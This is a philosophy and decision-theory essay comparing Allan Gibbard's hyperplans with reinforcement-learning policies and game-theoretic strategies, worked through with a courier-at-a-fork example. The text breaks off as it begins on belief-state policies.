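# Hyperplans and complete policies: permitted acts, ties, chance and the limits of finite agents

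## Plans for every contingency in ethics and in decision theory

A hyperplan is an imaginary plan that sorts the available acts into permitted and forbidden for every occasion on which anyone could have something to decide. Allan Gibbard, an American moral philosopher, used hyperplans in his book *Thinking How to Live* (2003) as part of a theory of what people mean when they say that someone ought to do something. In decision theory and reinforcement learning (the study of how a machine can learn from rewards what to do), a complete plan is called a "policy". It gives an act, or probabilities over acts, for every state of a decision problem, however unlikely the agent is to reach that state.

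Gibbard wanted complete plans for the sake of logic, while engineers want them to compute the best action. Both uses need some explanation, and the philosophical one is probably stranger.

### A logic for deciding

Two people can agree on every fact of natural science and still disagree about whether pleasure is the only thing worth wanting for its own sake. G. E. Moore argued from such cases a century ago, and Gibbard (2006), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, accepts the upshot of his argument. Suppose a man helps a stranger because he thinks he ought to. A full biological account of the man would include his thinking so, but it would contain no fact that he was right. Some philosophers conclude that there must be further, non-natural facts. Gibbard instead asks what the man's thinking consists in, and answers that to think an act is the thing to do is to plan to do it. Such theories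 are called expressivist because they explain a sentence about what to do by the state of mind a speaker expresses with it, not by a fact it describes.

Why plans, and not wishes or feelings? Earlier philosophers had tried both. Carnap and Russell took moral statements to express wishes, and Ayer tied them to emotions. But Holmes can think that he ought to pack and still prefer not to, as Yalcin (2022), in *Modeling with Hyperplans*, points out, so the thought can hardly be the preference. Planning looks more promising. Michael Bratman, whose work on intention spurred Gibbard's talk of planning, had argued that intentions are pieces of plans, and that they are states of mind in their own right which do not reduce to belief and desire. (Part of Bratman's explanation of why people have intentions at all is that they lack the mental resources to weigh everything afresh whenever the facts change.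 It is a little odd, then, that the theory should end up with plans that cover everything.)

Expressivists must also explain how such thoughts figure in reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* illustrates the difficulty with an argument from Peter Geach. If tormenting the cat is bad, then getting your little brother to torment it is bad. Tormenting the cat is bad. So getting your little brother to torment it is bad. The argument is valid. But suppose that the words "tormenting the cat is bad" only express disapproval. Someone who approves of tormenting cats can still accept the first premise, so the words do not express disapproval there, and the argument seems to rely on a shift in meaning between the first premise and the second.

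A familiar way to do the logic of factual beliefs is to represent each belief by the possible worlds it leaves open, where a possible world is a way things could be that settles every question of fact. A conclusion follows if it holds in every world that the premises leave open. Gibbard extends this method to plans. He pairs possible worlds with plans that cover every circumstance, and represents a state of mind by the pairs it leaves open. For instance, thinking an act permissible excludes every pair in which the act is a lie and the plan forbids lying.

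Geach's argument now comes out valid, with complete plans playing the role that rows play in a truth table. If "bad" means "forbidden" and the facts are held fixed, the first premise excludes every plan that forbids tormenting the cat but permits getting your brother to do it. The second excludes every plan that permits tormenting the cat. All the remaining plans forbid both, so anyone who accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion has no complete plan left to hold. The plans must be complete because a plan that didn't cover getting your brother to torment the cat would neither forbid nor permit it, and we couldn't tell whether the argument had passed the test.

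Actual people are not complete in this way, so the method needs an assumption that connects complete states of mind to theirs. Morton identifies it in *Gibbard's Principle of Commitment*. A person's present state of mind can be consistently extended, in many ways, until it includes a belief on every question of fact and a plan for every possible contingency. If a claim holds in all of these extensions, Gibbard counts the person as already committed to it. Someone who accepts Geach's two premises is therefore committed to the conclusion, even if they have never drawn it.

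Gibbard uses the fully decided thinker for another purpose in his *Reply to Commentators* (2022). Someone who had decided what to do in every circumstance a person might face would agree or disagree with any claim about what people ought to do. For Gibbard, this is a good part of what entitles such claims to be called true or false, although no natural fact makes them so. Some other kinds of sentence lack this feature. For example, an observer who knows everything, and so knows that a card player named Pete did not call, neither agrees nor disagrees with "If Pete called, he won".

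One objection to identifying thinking with planning is that people often think they ought to do something and then don't do it. Gibbard replied in 2003 that such a person is of more than one mind, and that someone who accepted in every relevant part of the mind that now was the time to defy the bully would defy him, if able to. T. M. Scanlon countered with a patient who is convinced that he must call his doctor for news of a possible cancer, dreads the answer, and does not call. Gibbard suspects that the patient is really thinking "I must call, but not quite yet", though he has more recently retreated to saying that one can be convinced and not act, but only inconsistently. This last position seems easier to defend. It also leaves the hyperplan largely intact, since the hyperplan was always a model of a coherent mind. Yalcin suggests that modelling a divided mind might require several sets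 of world-and-plan pairs instead of the single set needed for a coherent one, much as some philosophers already model people whose factual beliefs are incoherent.

A person can think two incompatible acts *okay*, so thinking an act okay is different from planning to do it. Gibbard (2009), in *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, therefore describes normative beliefs as states of planning or, more generally, restrictions on such states. Thinking an act okay restricts planning by ruling out any plan that forbids the act.

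### The Markov decision process

In the 1950s Richard Bellman studied problems in which each decision affects the next. His central idea was the principle of optimality. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* as the simple observation that optimal solutions must consist of optimal parts. If the quickest route from home to the station crosses a bridge, the part after the bridge must be the quickest route from there to the station. Route-planning algorithms and reinforcement learning both developed from this idea.

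The standard setting is the Markov decision process, a model of repeated choice. At each step the agent is in some state *s* and chooses an act *a* from those available in that state. The agent then receives a reward *r*, which is always a single number, and moves to a next state *s′*. The transition probabilities, written p(s′, r | s, a), say how likely each combination of next state and reward is, given the present state and act. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on nothing else. This is a requirement on how the states are described, more than on the world. If a van may be low on fuel, and the fuel affects what happens next, the state must include the fuel level.

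The agent's aim is to get as much reward as possible over the long run, and not merely at the next step. The quantity to maximise is the expected value of the return, which for an agent at time *t* is

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the next reward, Rₜ₊₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0 only the next reward matters, and as γ approaches 1 the agent gives later rewards more weight. Discounting can also keep the total finite in problems that never end. With γ = 0.9, for example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9), which is 10. Georgiev and colleagues consider the discount factor arbitrary, with little meaning in engineering, and would rather count what the agent actually uses, such as time or energy. They also identify conditions under which discounting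 stops an agent from reaching its goal. In a small example, discounting doesn't cause this problem, and it gives the agent a reason to avoid delay.

A policy, usually written π, gives the probability π(a | s) that the agent chooses act *a* in state *s*. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on a single act, written π(s), in each state. The value of a state *s* under a policy, v_π(s), is the agent's expected return when it starts in *s* and follows π from then on.

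Bellman's equation connects these values. It rests on the fact that a return is just the next reward plus the discounted return from the next step onwards, Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁. Taking expected values on both sides gives

v_π(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ v_π(s′) ]

where the inner sum runs over all next states and rewards. In words, the value of a state is the average, over everything that might happen next, of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. Suppose a robot on a grid moves north, south, east or west with equal probability and gets no reward for moving. If the four neighbouring cells have the values 2.3, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.7, their average is 0.75, and with γ = 0.9 the robot's own cell has the value 0.675. The neighbours' values depend on their own neighbours in turn, the robot's cell among them. This looks circular, but it is only a system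 of equations, one for each state, and when the number of states is finite and γ is below 1 it has exactly one solution.

That equation evaluates a policy somebody has already chosen. To find the best one, Bellman's optimality equation replaces the average over acts with a maximum:

v∗(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ v∗(s′) ]

The optimal value of a state, v∗(s), is what the agent can expect if it takes the best act now and goes on choosing best acts afterwards. The equation for v∗ restates the principle of optimality in symbols. Its solution also gives an optimal policy, which is to look one step ahead in each state and choose an act that attains the maximum. The optimal values are unique, but there may be several optimal policies because more than one act may attain the maximum.

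### A courier at a fork

The example from here on is a small decision process. A courier with a parcel stands at a fork in the road and can go Left to house A, go Right to house B, or Wait, which leads back to the fork. None of these acts earns a reward. At either house, the courier can Deliver the parcel for a reward of 10 or Dump it (throw it away) for no reward, and both acts end the process. The discount factor is 0.9 unless otherwise stated.

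| State | Act | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | Left | House A | 0 |
| Fork | Right | House B | 0 |
| Fork | Wait | Fork | 0 |
| House A | Deliver | End | 10 |
| House A | Dump | End | 0 |
| House B | Deliver | End | 10 |
| House B | Dump | End | 0 |

Each act has one possible result, so every transition probability is 1 or 0, and any chance in the example must come from how the courier chooses. The end state has value 0, since no reward comes after it.

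With three acts at the fork and two at each house, there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 deterministic policies. One of them is "Left at the fork, Deliver at house A, Dump at house B". A courier who starts at the fork and follows this policy will never see house B, yet the policy still gives an act for it. Directions to house A would not, and in this respect a policy is much more like a hyperplan than like an ordinary plan. A hyperplan also covers the courier at the fork and at each house, as well as everyone else in every other predicament.

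Georgiev and colleagues use "feedback plan" and "policy" as two names for a mapping from states to acts. Gibbard's hyperplan sounds like the same mapping on a far larger scale. Both specify what to do in every situation, which raises the question of whether they are the same thing.

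## Gibbard's hyperplan defined

A hyperplan gives the courier a set of one or more acts for each occasion, without assigning them probabilities. A policy instead gives a single act or probabilities over acts.

Gibbard formally defines a hyperplan in *Thinking How to Live*. An occasion *s* is a triple ⟨w, i, t⟩, where *w* is a possible world, *i* is an agent in that world, and *t* is a time at which the agent has a choice. The set a(s) contains the agent's alternatives, which are the maximally specific acts open to the agent at that time. A hyperplan *p* is a function that assigns to every occasion a non-empty subset p(s) of a(s). The acts in p(s) are permitted, and the other acts in a(s) are forbidden.

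Because the agent is part of the occasion, a single hyperplan covers everybody. Holmes on the platform and Watson on the platform are two occasions, even at the same moment in the same world, and the function assigns a value to each.

Alternatives are maximally specific, so one that involves packing also specifies which bag to pack, in what order and how fast. Packing itself is a feature that some alternatives have and others lack, and a hyperplan requires packing if every alternative it permits has that feature. If general acts such as packing could also be alternatives, a plan might permit packing but forbid every particular way of doing it, and nobody could follow such a plan.

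The philosopher Mark Schroeder misread Gibbard as assuming that a fully decided planner has always decided either to do a given act or not to do it. Yalcin (2016) points out in *Expressivism by force* that a hyperplan can permit both. For example, it permits both packing and not packing whenever some of the permitted alternatives involve packing and others don't.

Earlier in the book, Gibbard describes the same thing informally. For each alternative on each occasion, adopting the plan means "either rejecting the alternative or rejecting rejecting it". (The repeated "rejecting" is intentional. Yalcin's 2022 chapter accidentally omits it, so the plan described there rejects every alternative.) Gibbard describes permitting an act as rejecting its rejection. Permitting an act takes more than not rejecting it, since someone who has never thought about the act has not rejected it either.

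The two versions are not quite equivalent. The informal one goes through the alternatives one at a time, so a plan could satisfy it by rejecting all of them. The formal definition excludes this by requiring p(s) to be non-empty. Gibbard would want this requirement because the alternatives are all the acts open to the agent, including standing still. The agent will do one of them whatever happens, and a plan that forbade them all would not help in deciding which.

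Still, the requirement conflicts with some philosophers' belief that there are dilemmas in which everything a person could do is forbidden. Sartre described a young man in occupied France whose mother needs his care and who also feels a strong obligation to join the resistance. He can't do both. If both were required, only an act that did both would be permitted, and he has no such act available, so no hyperplan can require both.

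Gibbard discussed this case in his 2022 replies, and he thinks "ought" is ambiguous. In a weak sense the young man ought to do both, because a significant consideration favours each. But if he asked what he ought to do in the end, and firmly answered both that he ought to care for his mother and that he ought to join up, his answers would conflict. A hyperplan answers this second question, and it can require one of the two acts or permit either. A believer in tragic dilemmas could still say that the young man should feel terrible whichever he does. That is a claim about what to feel, and the definition doesn't exclude it.

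### Sixty-three hyperplans for a courier

A set of *n* acts has 2ⁿ subsets, one of which is empty, so an occasion with *n* alternatives has 2ⁿ − 1 possible sets of permitted acts.

| State | Possible sets of permitted acts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Fork | {Left}, {Right}, {Wait}, {Left, Right}, {Left, Wait}, {Right, Wait}, {Left, Right, Wait} | 2³ − 1 = 7 |
| House A | {Deliver}, {Dump}, {Deliver, Dump} | 2² − 1 = 3 |
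| House B | {Deliver}, {Dump}, {Deliver, Dump} | 2² − 1 = 3 |

A hyperplan can combine any row entry for the fork with any entry for each house, so there are 7 × 3 × 3 = 63 hyperplans. Twelve of them permit exactly one act in every state. Gibbard calls these strategies, and they correspond one to one with the courier's twelve deterministic policies. The other 51 permit more than one act in at least one state. If Gibbard allowed empty sets, there would be 8 × 4 × 4 = 128 functions, so requiring non-empty sets excludes slightly more than half of them.

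The count of 63 includes only hyperplans that treat every visit to a state alike, which is a simplification. Gibbard's occasions include a time, so a courier who waits at the fork is in the same state later but on a new occasion. A hyperplan could permit waiting on the first visit and forbid it on the second. Without the restriction there would be infinitely many hyperplans, even for the courier alone, because the example doesn't limit how often the courier can wait.

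### Holmes and his packing

Nobody has decided what to do on every occasion, so Gibbard uses a set of hyperplans to describe an actual person. Schroeter and Schroeter (2005), in *Is Gibbard a Realist?*, illustrate this with Joe, who has decided to court Cunégonde and has settled very little else. The set of all hyperplans on which Joe courts Cunégonde represents his state of planning. These hyperplans differ on everything he has left unsettled. The goddess Hera, who has decided about everything, accepts exactly one hyperplan.

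So the more a planner decides, the fewer hyperplans she leaves open. A courier who has decided nothing leaves all 63 open. If she decides that dumping the parcel at house A is forbidden, 7 × 1 × 3 = 21 remain. If she also forbids waiting at the fork, 3 × 1 × 3 = 9 remain.

Sets of hyperplans can also represent states of mind that a list of permitted and forbidden acts cannot. Suppose she has decided that Left and Right are either both permitted or both forbidden, but hasn't decided which. That leaves three possibilities at the fork, and 27 of the 63 hyperplans. The 63 hyperplans form 2⁶³ − 1 non-empty sets, so they can represent more than nine quintillion states of mind.

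People are also uncertain about facts. To represent this uncertainty, Gibbard uses the philosopher David Lewis's idea of a centred world, a possible world with an individual and a time marked in it. The marking is needed because a person could have a complete description of the world from outside and still not know where she is in it. Holmes, for example, may know that the train leaves at noon but not whether it is noon yet. An occasion is a centred world whose marked individual has something to decide.

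In Gibbard's pairs, centred worlds take the place of plain possible worlds. A fact-plan pair ⟨c, h⟩ therefore consists of a centred world *c* and a hyperplan *h*, and a set of such pairs, P, represents everything Holmes thinks about how things are and what to do. Holmes thinks it isn't too late to catch the train if it isn't too late at *c* for every pair ⟨c, h⟩ in P. The hyperplans play no part in that belief. They do play a part in his thinking that he ought to pack, which Yalcin states as a condition on the same pairs:

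For every ⟨c, h⟩ in P, every act in h(c) is one in which the agent packs.

Suppose that Holmes can pack a bag, pack a trunk or smoke his pipe, and that each of these acts is fully specific. He isn't sure whether the train leaves at noon or at one, so he leaves open two centred worlds. He also leaves open two hyperplans. In both worlds, *h₁* permits only the bag, while *h₂* permits the bag or the trunk. This gives four pairs of a world and a hyperplan. Every act permitted in any of them is a way of packing, so Holmes thinks he ought to pack, although he hasn't settled whether the trunk is okay. If he also leaves open a third hyperplan, which permits the bag or the pipe, he no longer thinks he ought to pack. He still thinks that packing the bag is okay, because all three hyperplans permit it.

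The definition of Holmes's thought that he ought to pack has to mention *c* as well as the hyperplans he leaves open, because a hyperplan permits or forbids packing only on a particular occasion. Holmes also can't think he ought to pack unless he believes he can. His thought therefore depends on his factual beliefs as well as on his plans. The same is true of his thoughts about other people. For Holmes to think that Watson ought to pack, we move the marker in each centred world from Holmes to Watson and ask what the hyperplan permits there. Although Holmes can't decide on Watson's behalf, he can decide what to do for the case of being in Watson's position.

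Yalcin raises a puzzle about pairing worlds with hyperplans. Suppose Holmes leaves open only ⟨c, h⟩ and ⟨c′, h′⟩, where *h* requires packing at *c* and *h′* requires it at *c′*. The definition allows *h* to forbid packing at *c′* and *h′* to forbid it at *c*. Holmes would then think he ought to pack, even though each plan he leaves open forbids packing in circumstances that, for all he knows, are his own. Gibbard says elsewhere in the book that a plan must treat alike any occasions the agent cannot tell apart, which would prevent this clash. But then it no longer matters which hyperplan goes with which world, and a set of worlds and a separate set of hyperplans would work as well as a set of pairs.

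Gibbard accepted this in 2022 for Holmes's judgment about what he himself should do now, but not for an observer's judgment about Holmes. I think an example like the lying case shows why he was right to keep the pairs. Watson may be sure that Holmes's last remark was permissible without knowing whether it was a lie or whether lying is permissible. Watson leaves open every combination except the one in which Holmes lied and the plan forbids lying. A set of worlds and a separate set of hyperplans can't exclude only that combination, because any world in the first set could go with any hyperplan in the second.

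### From systems of norms to plans

Most of this apparatus is older than the word "hyperplan". In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Gibbard argued that someone who calls something rational expresses acceptance of a system of norms. James Dreier explains in *Transforming expressivism* (1999) that this analysis covers plain assertions and denials that something is rational, but not more complex sentences. To handle those, Gibbard developed what he called a normative logic. He combined complete systems of norms with complete factual possibilities, and took a normative belief to rule out the combinations that don't fit it. The complete system of norms has the same role there as the hyperplan has in the 2003 book.

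In a 2009 lecture, Gibbard said he had changed his account of the state of mind that normative statements express, from accepting a system of norms to something like having a plan. For example, we might think that our evidence warrants belief in natural selection and that Hume's did not. According to Gibbard, to think this is roughly to have a plan that calls for believing the theory given today's evidence, and for not believing it given only Hume's. Schroeter and Schroeter see no break between the two books, because Gibbard suggests that systems of norms could be built from simple plans.

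Plans do have the advantage of being familiar and clearly subject to a demand for consistency. There is arguably nothing wrong with Joe having mixed feelings about courting Cunégonde, but there is if he plans to court her and also plans not to. By contrast, Gibbard had to propose the state of accepting a norm as a psychological hypothesis, and he conceded in 2022 that specially normative states are not part of standard psychology.

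People don't ordinarily plan what to believe or how to feel, but Gibbard wanted his plans to cover both. He mostly gave up the word "plan" in later writings because he had to keep disclaiming its ordinary associations. By 2022 he preferred to speak of what people permit themselves, forbid themselves and require of themselves. That vocabulary is closer to the formal definition, which never mentioned planning in the ordinary sense.

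### What hyperplans are made of

Mathematically, a hyperplan is a function, but Gibbard and Yalcin disagree about what the function represents and whether it can help explain normative thinking.

For Gibbard, a hyperplan is a maximal state of decision, the state an ideal planner like Hera would be in. He understands centred worlds similarly, as completely opinionated states of factual belief. Believing that grass is green then consists in ruling out the state of mind of rejecting the thought that grass is green. Gibbard takes disagreement between states of mind as basic and doesn't explain it further.

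Yalcin objects to this circularity. The theory was supposed to explain what normative states of mind are, but if all we can say about a hyperplan is that it resembles the mind of a completely decided agent, the explanation relies on an unexplained notion of those same states. He thinks possible worlds don't raise the same suspicion because most philosophers who use them to model belief also accept them for other reasons.

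His remedy is to build hyperplans out of possible situations. An option is the set of centred worlds in which the agent takes it, and a hyperplan is a function from a set of available options to some subset of them. None of the ingredients is a state of mind. (Houses A and B offer the same two acts, so a function that started from the options alone would have to treat the houses alike, unless the options themselves specified the house. In his 2022 chapter Yalcin has the function start from the centred world, as Gibbard's does, which avoids the problem.)

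However, this construction can't answer the charge of circularity by itself. A function from occasions to sets of acts could equally list the acts that Watson would find amusing, so something has to make it a record of what a person permits. Yalcin recognises this and asks what about an agent makes one set of fact-plan pairs the right model of her mind and another the wrong one. He calls this the foundational question.

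Yalcin's answer adds planning to Lewis's account of belief and desire, which identifies these states by their role in producing action. People tend to act in ways that would conform to their plans if their factual beliefs were true. When a plan leaves several options open, they tend to choose the one that best satisfies their preferences. For example, a courier who permits herself either road but likes the view from the left one will usually go left. When people have no plan for a situation, they act on belief and desire alone.

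Gibbard replies to the circularity worry in much the same way. He compares his position with that of Ayer, who held that to believe a thing good is to approve of it. Ayer can answer a critic who says that approving of something is just believing it good, because he can describe approval independently, by the tendency to promote what one approves of. Gibbard says that we can likewise identify permitting, forbidding and requiring an act of oneself by their role in coming to act. Someone who has resolved all uncertainty permits herself one or more alternatives and forbids herself the rest. If she permits only one, she does it. This seems to me a good answer, and it doesn't need Yalcin's set theory. Yalcin's own answer is also persuasive mainly because of his account of how people act.

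Yalcin and Gibbard still disagree about how to explain inconsistency. Schroeder (2008), in *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation*, argues that no expressivist has explained why "murdering is wrong" and "murdering is not wrong" are inconsistent. Yalcin explains the inconsistency of two states of mind by their contents. If no fact-plan pair fits both, nobody can coherently be in both. Gibbard thinks a truly expressivist account can't start from the consistency of contents, so he starts from disagreement. He admits that it might look illegitimate to leave disagreement unexplained, but replies that his opponents rely on an unexplained notion of truth.

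Yalcin finds that a touch glib, given how much Lewis and Robert Stalnaker have written about what gives thoughts their content. But Gibbard has a better argument. There could not be water without H₂O, yet someone who knows no chemistry can believe she is drinking water without believing she is drinking H₂O. To model her belief, we seem to need possibilities in which she is drinking water but not H₂O, and these are possible only in the sense that a person could coherently think them. In that case possible worlds also depend on thought, and Yalcin's construction is still circular. Yalcin doubts that the usual approach needs such possibilities, but he doesn't settle the matter and says he would accept a tie.

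Treating complete states as states of mind has a further difficulty. Morton has no belief about whether the next prime minister of Canada will be a woman, and he knows that he has none. If his beliefs were completed by only adding to them, he might believe that the next prime minister will be a woman and also that he does not believe it. Morton doubts that a real agent could cope with many beliefs like this, and he doesn't know what would count as a plan for such a being. Defining a complete state as a function avoids this difficulty, because a function isn't a thinker that could be confused about its own beliefs.

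Yalcin arrives at a similar combination from ordinary conditional thoughts. Holmes thinks he ought to pack, but he also thinks that if it's too late to catch the train, he needn't. To evaluate the second thought, Yalcin takes Holmes's present information, adds that it is too late, and asks what Holmes's hyperplans permit given the result. But the result describes a situation in which it is too late and Holmes doesn't believe that it is, and Holmes could not coherently believe himself to be in that situation. Yalcin concludes that ideally decided states of mind can't account for all thinking about what to do. He proposes hyperplans that take bodies of information as inputs, even if no one's state of belief could consist of exactly that information.

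Gibbard wrote that he did not follow this conclusion. On his understanding of the case, what Holmes ought to do depends on the information Holmes will have when it is time to act. A single hyperplan can require Holmes to pack if he hasn't heard that the train is gone and permit him not to pack if he has, so the news can change his factual beliefs without changing his plans. This explains well why Holmes stops packing when he hears the news. I'm less sure it explains what he thought beforehand, which was that he needn't pack if the train had gone, whether or not he found out.

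## What a complete plan has to cover

Holmes might plan to pack, take a cab and catch the noon train. This is a plan of action, which covers what he will do on the path he expects to take, with perhaps a provision or two in case the cab is late. The courier's plan of action might be to go Left and then Deliver. It leaves out house B, because a courier who follows it never gets there.

Game theorists require more, because a player's strategy must give an act for every history after which it is that player's turn, where a history is the sequence of moves so far. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*, stress that these include histories that the player's own earlier moves rule out, so a strategy is not what we would naturally call a plan of action. One of their examples is a short game between two players, here called Ann and Ben. Ann can Stop or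 Pass. If she passes, Ben can Stop or Pass. If he passes too, Ann ends the game by choosing Share or Keep.

| Course of play | Ann's ranking | Ben's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops | 3rd | 4th |
| Ann passes, Ben stops | 4th | 2nd |
| Both pass, Ann shares | 2nd | 1st |
| Both pass, Ann keeps | 1st | 3rd |

Ann has four strategies, since she has two acts at each of two points. Two of the four begin with Stop, and they differ only in what she would do at a point she can't reach after stopping. Someone interested only in how the game will go could merge these two, leaving three. Osborne and Rubinstein call these reduced strategies. A reduced strategy omits the positions that a player's own moves rule out, but still covers whatever the other player might do.

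Yet we need the omitted instruction to explain why Ann should stop. If she had the choice between Share and Keep, she would keep. Ben can work this out, so he would stop if she passed. That would give Ann her worst result, so she does better to stop at once. But if Ben expected her to share, he would pass, and Ann would do better to pass than to stop.

The instruction to keep is hard to see as part of Ann's plan, because she doesn't plan to reach the point where it would apply. Osborne and Rubinstein suggest interpreting it as Ben's belief about what she would do if she departed from her plan. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, had already argued that the conventional interpretation of a strategy doesn't fit how game theorists use the notion, and that the mismatch often causes confusion. He endorses the view that an equilibrium strategy describes a player's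 plan together with the considerations that make it optimal.

Awkwardly, this interpretation means we can no longer say without qualification that Ann chooses her strategy, because she doesn't choose what Ben believes. With three or more players, it also requires all the others to hold the same beliefs about what she would do, even after she has departed from her plan.

The beliefs themselves can be implausible. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a chain store that faces one potential competitor in each of many cities, one city at a time. In each city the store gets 5 if the competitor stays out, 2 if the competitor enters and the store cooperates, and 0 if the store fights. Competitors want to enter only if the store won't fight. In the last city the store has nothing to gain from a fight, so it will cooperate. It then has nothing to gain from a fight in the city before that, and the same reasoning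 applies to each earlier city. The resulting strategy has the store cooperate after every history, including one in which it has fought twenty entrants in a row. After those fights, the twenty-first competitor must still expect cooperation. Osborne and Rubinstein rightly find that unappealing, because the fights are good evidence that the store is not following the strategy.

A history lists the players' moves but not their reasons for making them, whereas one of Gibbard's occasions includes a whole possible world. A hyperplan can therefore treat a store that has fought out of stubbornness differently from one that has fought by mistake. It also covers positions that the plan itself rules out, and its verdicts there are about what to do, not about what somebody else expects. For example, a hyperplan can forbid making promises one can't keep and still settle what to do after making one, a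 question people do think about, often at length.

For a single agent with no opponent, Roy (2005) calls the extra instructions superfluous in *What does Game Theory have to do with Plans?* He compares strategies with the plans Bratman describes, which leave details for later because people can't plan everything in advance. An ideal agent can work everything out in advance without effort, so Roy argues that for such an agent, a complete strategy is equivalent to a plan that covers only the positions it could lead to. Both produce the same actions, but the extra instructions still matter when we ask whether the plan is a good one.

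### Twelve policies for the courier

The courier's 12 deterministic policies reduce to five plans of action for someone who starts at the fork.

| Plan of action | Policies that lead to it | Return from the fork |
|---|---|---|
| Left, then Deliver | 2 | 9 |
| Left, then Dump | 2 | 0 |
| Right, then Deliver | 2 | 9 |
| Right, then Dump | 2 | 0 |
| Wait forever | 4 | 0 |

A courier who goes Left and delivers gets nothing on the first step and 10 on the second, so the return is 0.9 × 10 = 9. This is the highest possible return from the fork, and four policies achieve it. One of them is "Left at the fork, Deliver at house A, Dump at house B". Its last instruction doesn't reduce the return for a courier who starts at the fork. But a courier who starts at house B, or ends up there because of a closed road, would dump a parcel worth 10. Only two policies are best in every state. Both deliver at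 both houses, and one goes Left while the other goes Right.

In reinforcement learning, only these two count as optimal policies, because an optimal policy must attain the optimal value v∗(s) in every state. Game theorists draw the same distinction. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. With only one player, the strategy just has to be best from the start, so all four policies qualify. A subgame perfect equilibrium must remain an equilibrium after every history, even one the players would never reach, so only two of the four qualify.

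The instruction for house B also affects how the courier should compare the roads, much as Ann's last choice affects her first. If the courier plans to dump the parcel at house B, going Right is worth 0, and Left looks like the only sensible choice. If she plans to deliver at both houses, Left and Right are tied. So she needs a good plan for house B to see the tie, even though she may never go there.

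### Policies with and without memory

All 12 policies are Markov policies, meaning that the act depends only on the present state. (Some writers let a Markov policy depend on the time as well, and call it "stationary" if it doesn't.) A history-dependent policy can depend on everything that has happened so far. One example is "Wait twice, then go Left and deliver", which earns 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. None of the 12 can do this, because the courier is in the same state on every visit to the fork, and so would either never wait there or wait forever.

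Memory can't help this courier earn more, because what happens next depends only on her state and her act. Whatever she can achieve from the fork after one history, she can also achieve after another. More generally, in any Markov decision process with finitely many states and acts and a discount factor below 1, some deterministic Markov policy does at least as well from every state as any history-dependent policy. Engineers can ignore the past, provided the states include everything in it that affects the future.

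A hyperplan can depend on the past because each occasion includes a world with its whole history. The past can also affect what is permitted without affecting reward. Whether the courier may dump the parcel plausibly depends on whether she promised to deliver it, even if the promise makes no difference to what happens next. To make a Markov policy respect the promise, an engineer would have to add it to the state, like the fuel in the van.

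### One decision problem and every possible agent

None of the courier's policies covers a flat tyre, because a flat tyre is not one of the three states. A policy is complete only relative to a list of states that somebody has drawn up. Rubinstein defends this kind of selectivity in models of games, holding that a good model describes the relevant factors as the decision-makers perceive them and need not reproduce the physical rules. A hyperplan is not limited to such a list, so it covers the flat tyre, along with every predicament of every other possible agent.

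If we treated all of these occasions as states of one decision process, it would split into separate problems for separate agents, with no single return to maximise, because nothing Holmes does will turn him into Watson. Watson's place on the platform is therefore out of Holmes's reach in a much stronger sense than house B is out of the courier's, since she would get to house B if she followed a different policy.

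Gibbard includes Watson's occasions in a hyperplan to represent Holmes's opinions about what Watson ought to do. The usual practical reason for covering unlikely states, that the agent might end up in one, doesn't apply to these occasions. Engineers don't use a policy to represent the courier's opinions about other couriers. Restricting a hyperplan to the courier's own problem gives a set of permitted acts for each of her occasions, but we can't recover the hyperplan from that restriction, let alone from a policy.

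### Occasions the agent cannot tell apart

A possible world contains much that the agent can't know, so a function defined on occasions could give instructions that nobody can follow. Gibbard's examples are "Buy low, sell high" and the advice to keep away from radioactivity, which are of little use to someone who can't tell whether a price is low or a rock is radioactive. He therefore requires that an agent have the same alternatives on subjectively equivalent occasions, and that a plan permit the same ones. This requirement affects what counts as an alternative. As Yalcin explains, a door hidden behind a curtain is not an option for someone who doesn't know it is there.

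Suppose the label on the courier's parcel is smudged, and only one of the two houses is right. The fork now gives two occasions, one in a world where house A is right and one in a world where house B is. Without Gibbard's requirement, a hyperplan could pair any of the seven sets of permitted acts on the first occasion with any of the seven on the second, which makes 49 combinations. One of them requires Left if A is right and Right if B is. With the requirement, the two sets must be the same, so seven combinations remain.

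Gibbard doesn't seem to define subjective equivalence, as Yalcin notes. The definition should require more than that the agent can't tell two occasions apart by comparing them. The courier can't tell a tank with 40 litres of fuel from one with 39.9, or 39.9 from 39.8, and so on down to an empty tank. If a plan had to permit the same acts at each pair of neighbouring fuel levels, it would have to permit the same acts with a full tank as with an empty one. A safer definition would count two occasions as equivalent only if everything the agent has to go on is the same in both.

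Game theory has a similar device, the information set, which groups together positions that a player cannot distinguish. In Roy's example, a woman chooses between a football match and a concert, and then her partner makes the same choice. If he knows what she chose, he has four strategies, because he can respond to each of her choices in two ways. If he doesn't, his two positions belong to one information set. A strategy must then give the same act for both, and he has only two. The same acts must also be available at both positions, or he could work out where he was from the acts on offer. This matches Gibbard's requirement about alternatives. (An information set can even include two positions on the same route, as with an absent-minded driver who can't remember whether he has already passed an exit.)

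The two ideas may give different results when an agent is careless. Roy emphasises that information sets represent the information available in the game, not a player's bad memory or failure to notice something. Suppose the courier drives past a clear sign to the right house without reading it. In a game, the sign would put her two positions in separate information sets. Gibbard asks for features that are available to the agent and that she can recognise, and it is unclear whether an unread sign qualifies. If it does, a plan can require her to follow the sign, and she fails to carry out that plan. Otherwise, the plan has to permit the same acts whichever way the sign points.

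### Belief-state policies

An information set doesn't include how likely each position is. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent doesn't see the state, but receives observations whose probabilities depend on it. Her belief state *b* assigns a probability to each possible state. After she chooses an act *a* and receives an observation *o*, Bayes' rule gives her new belief state:

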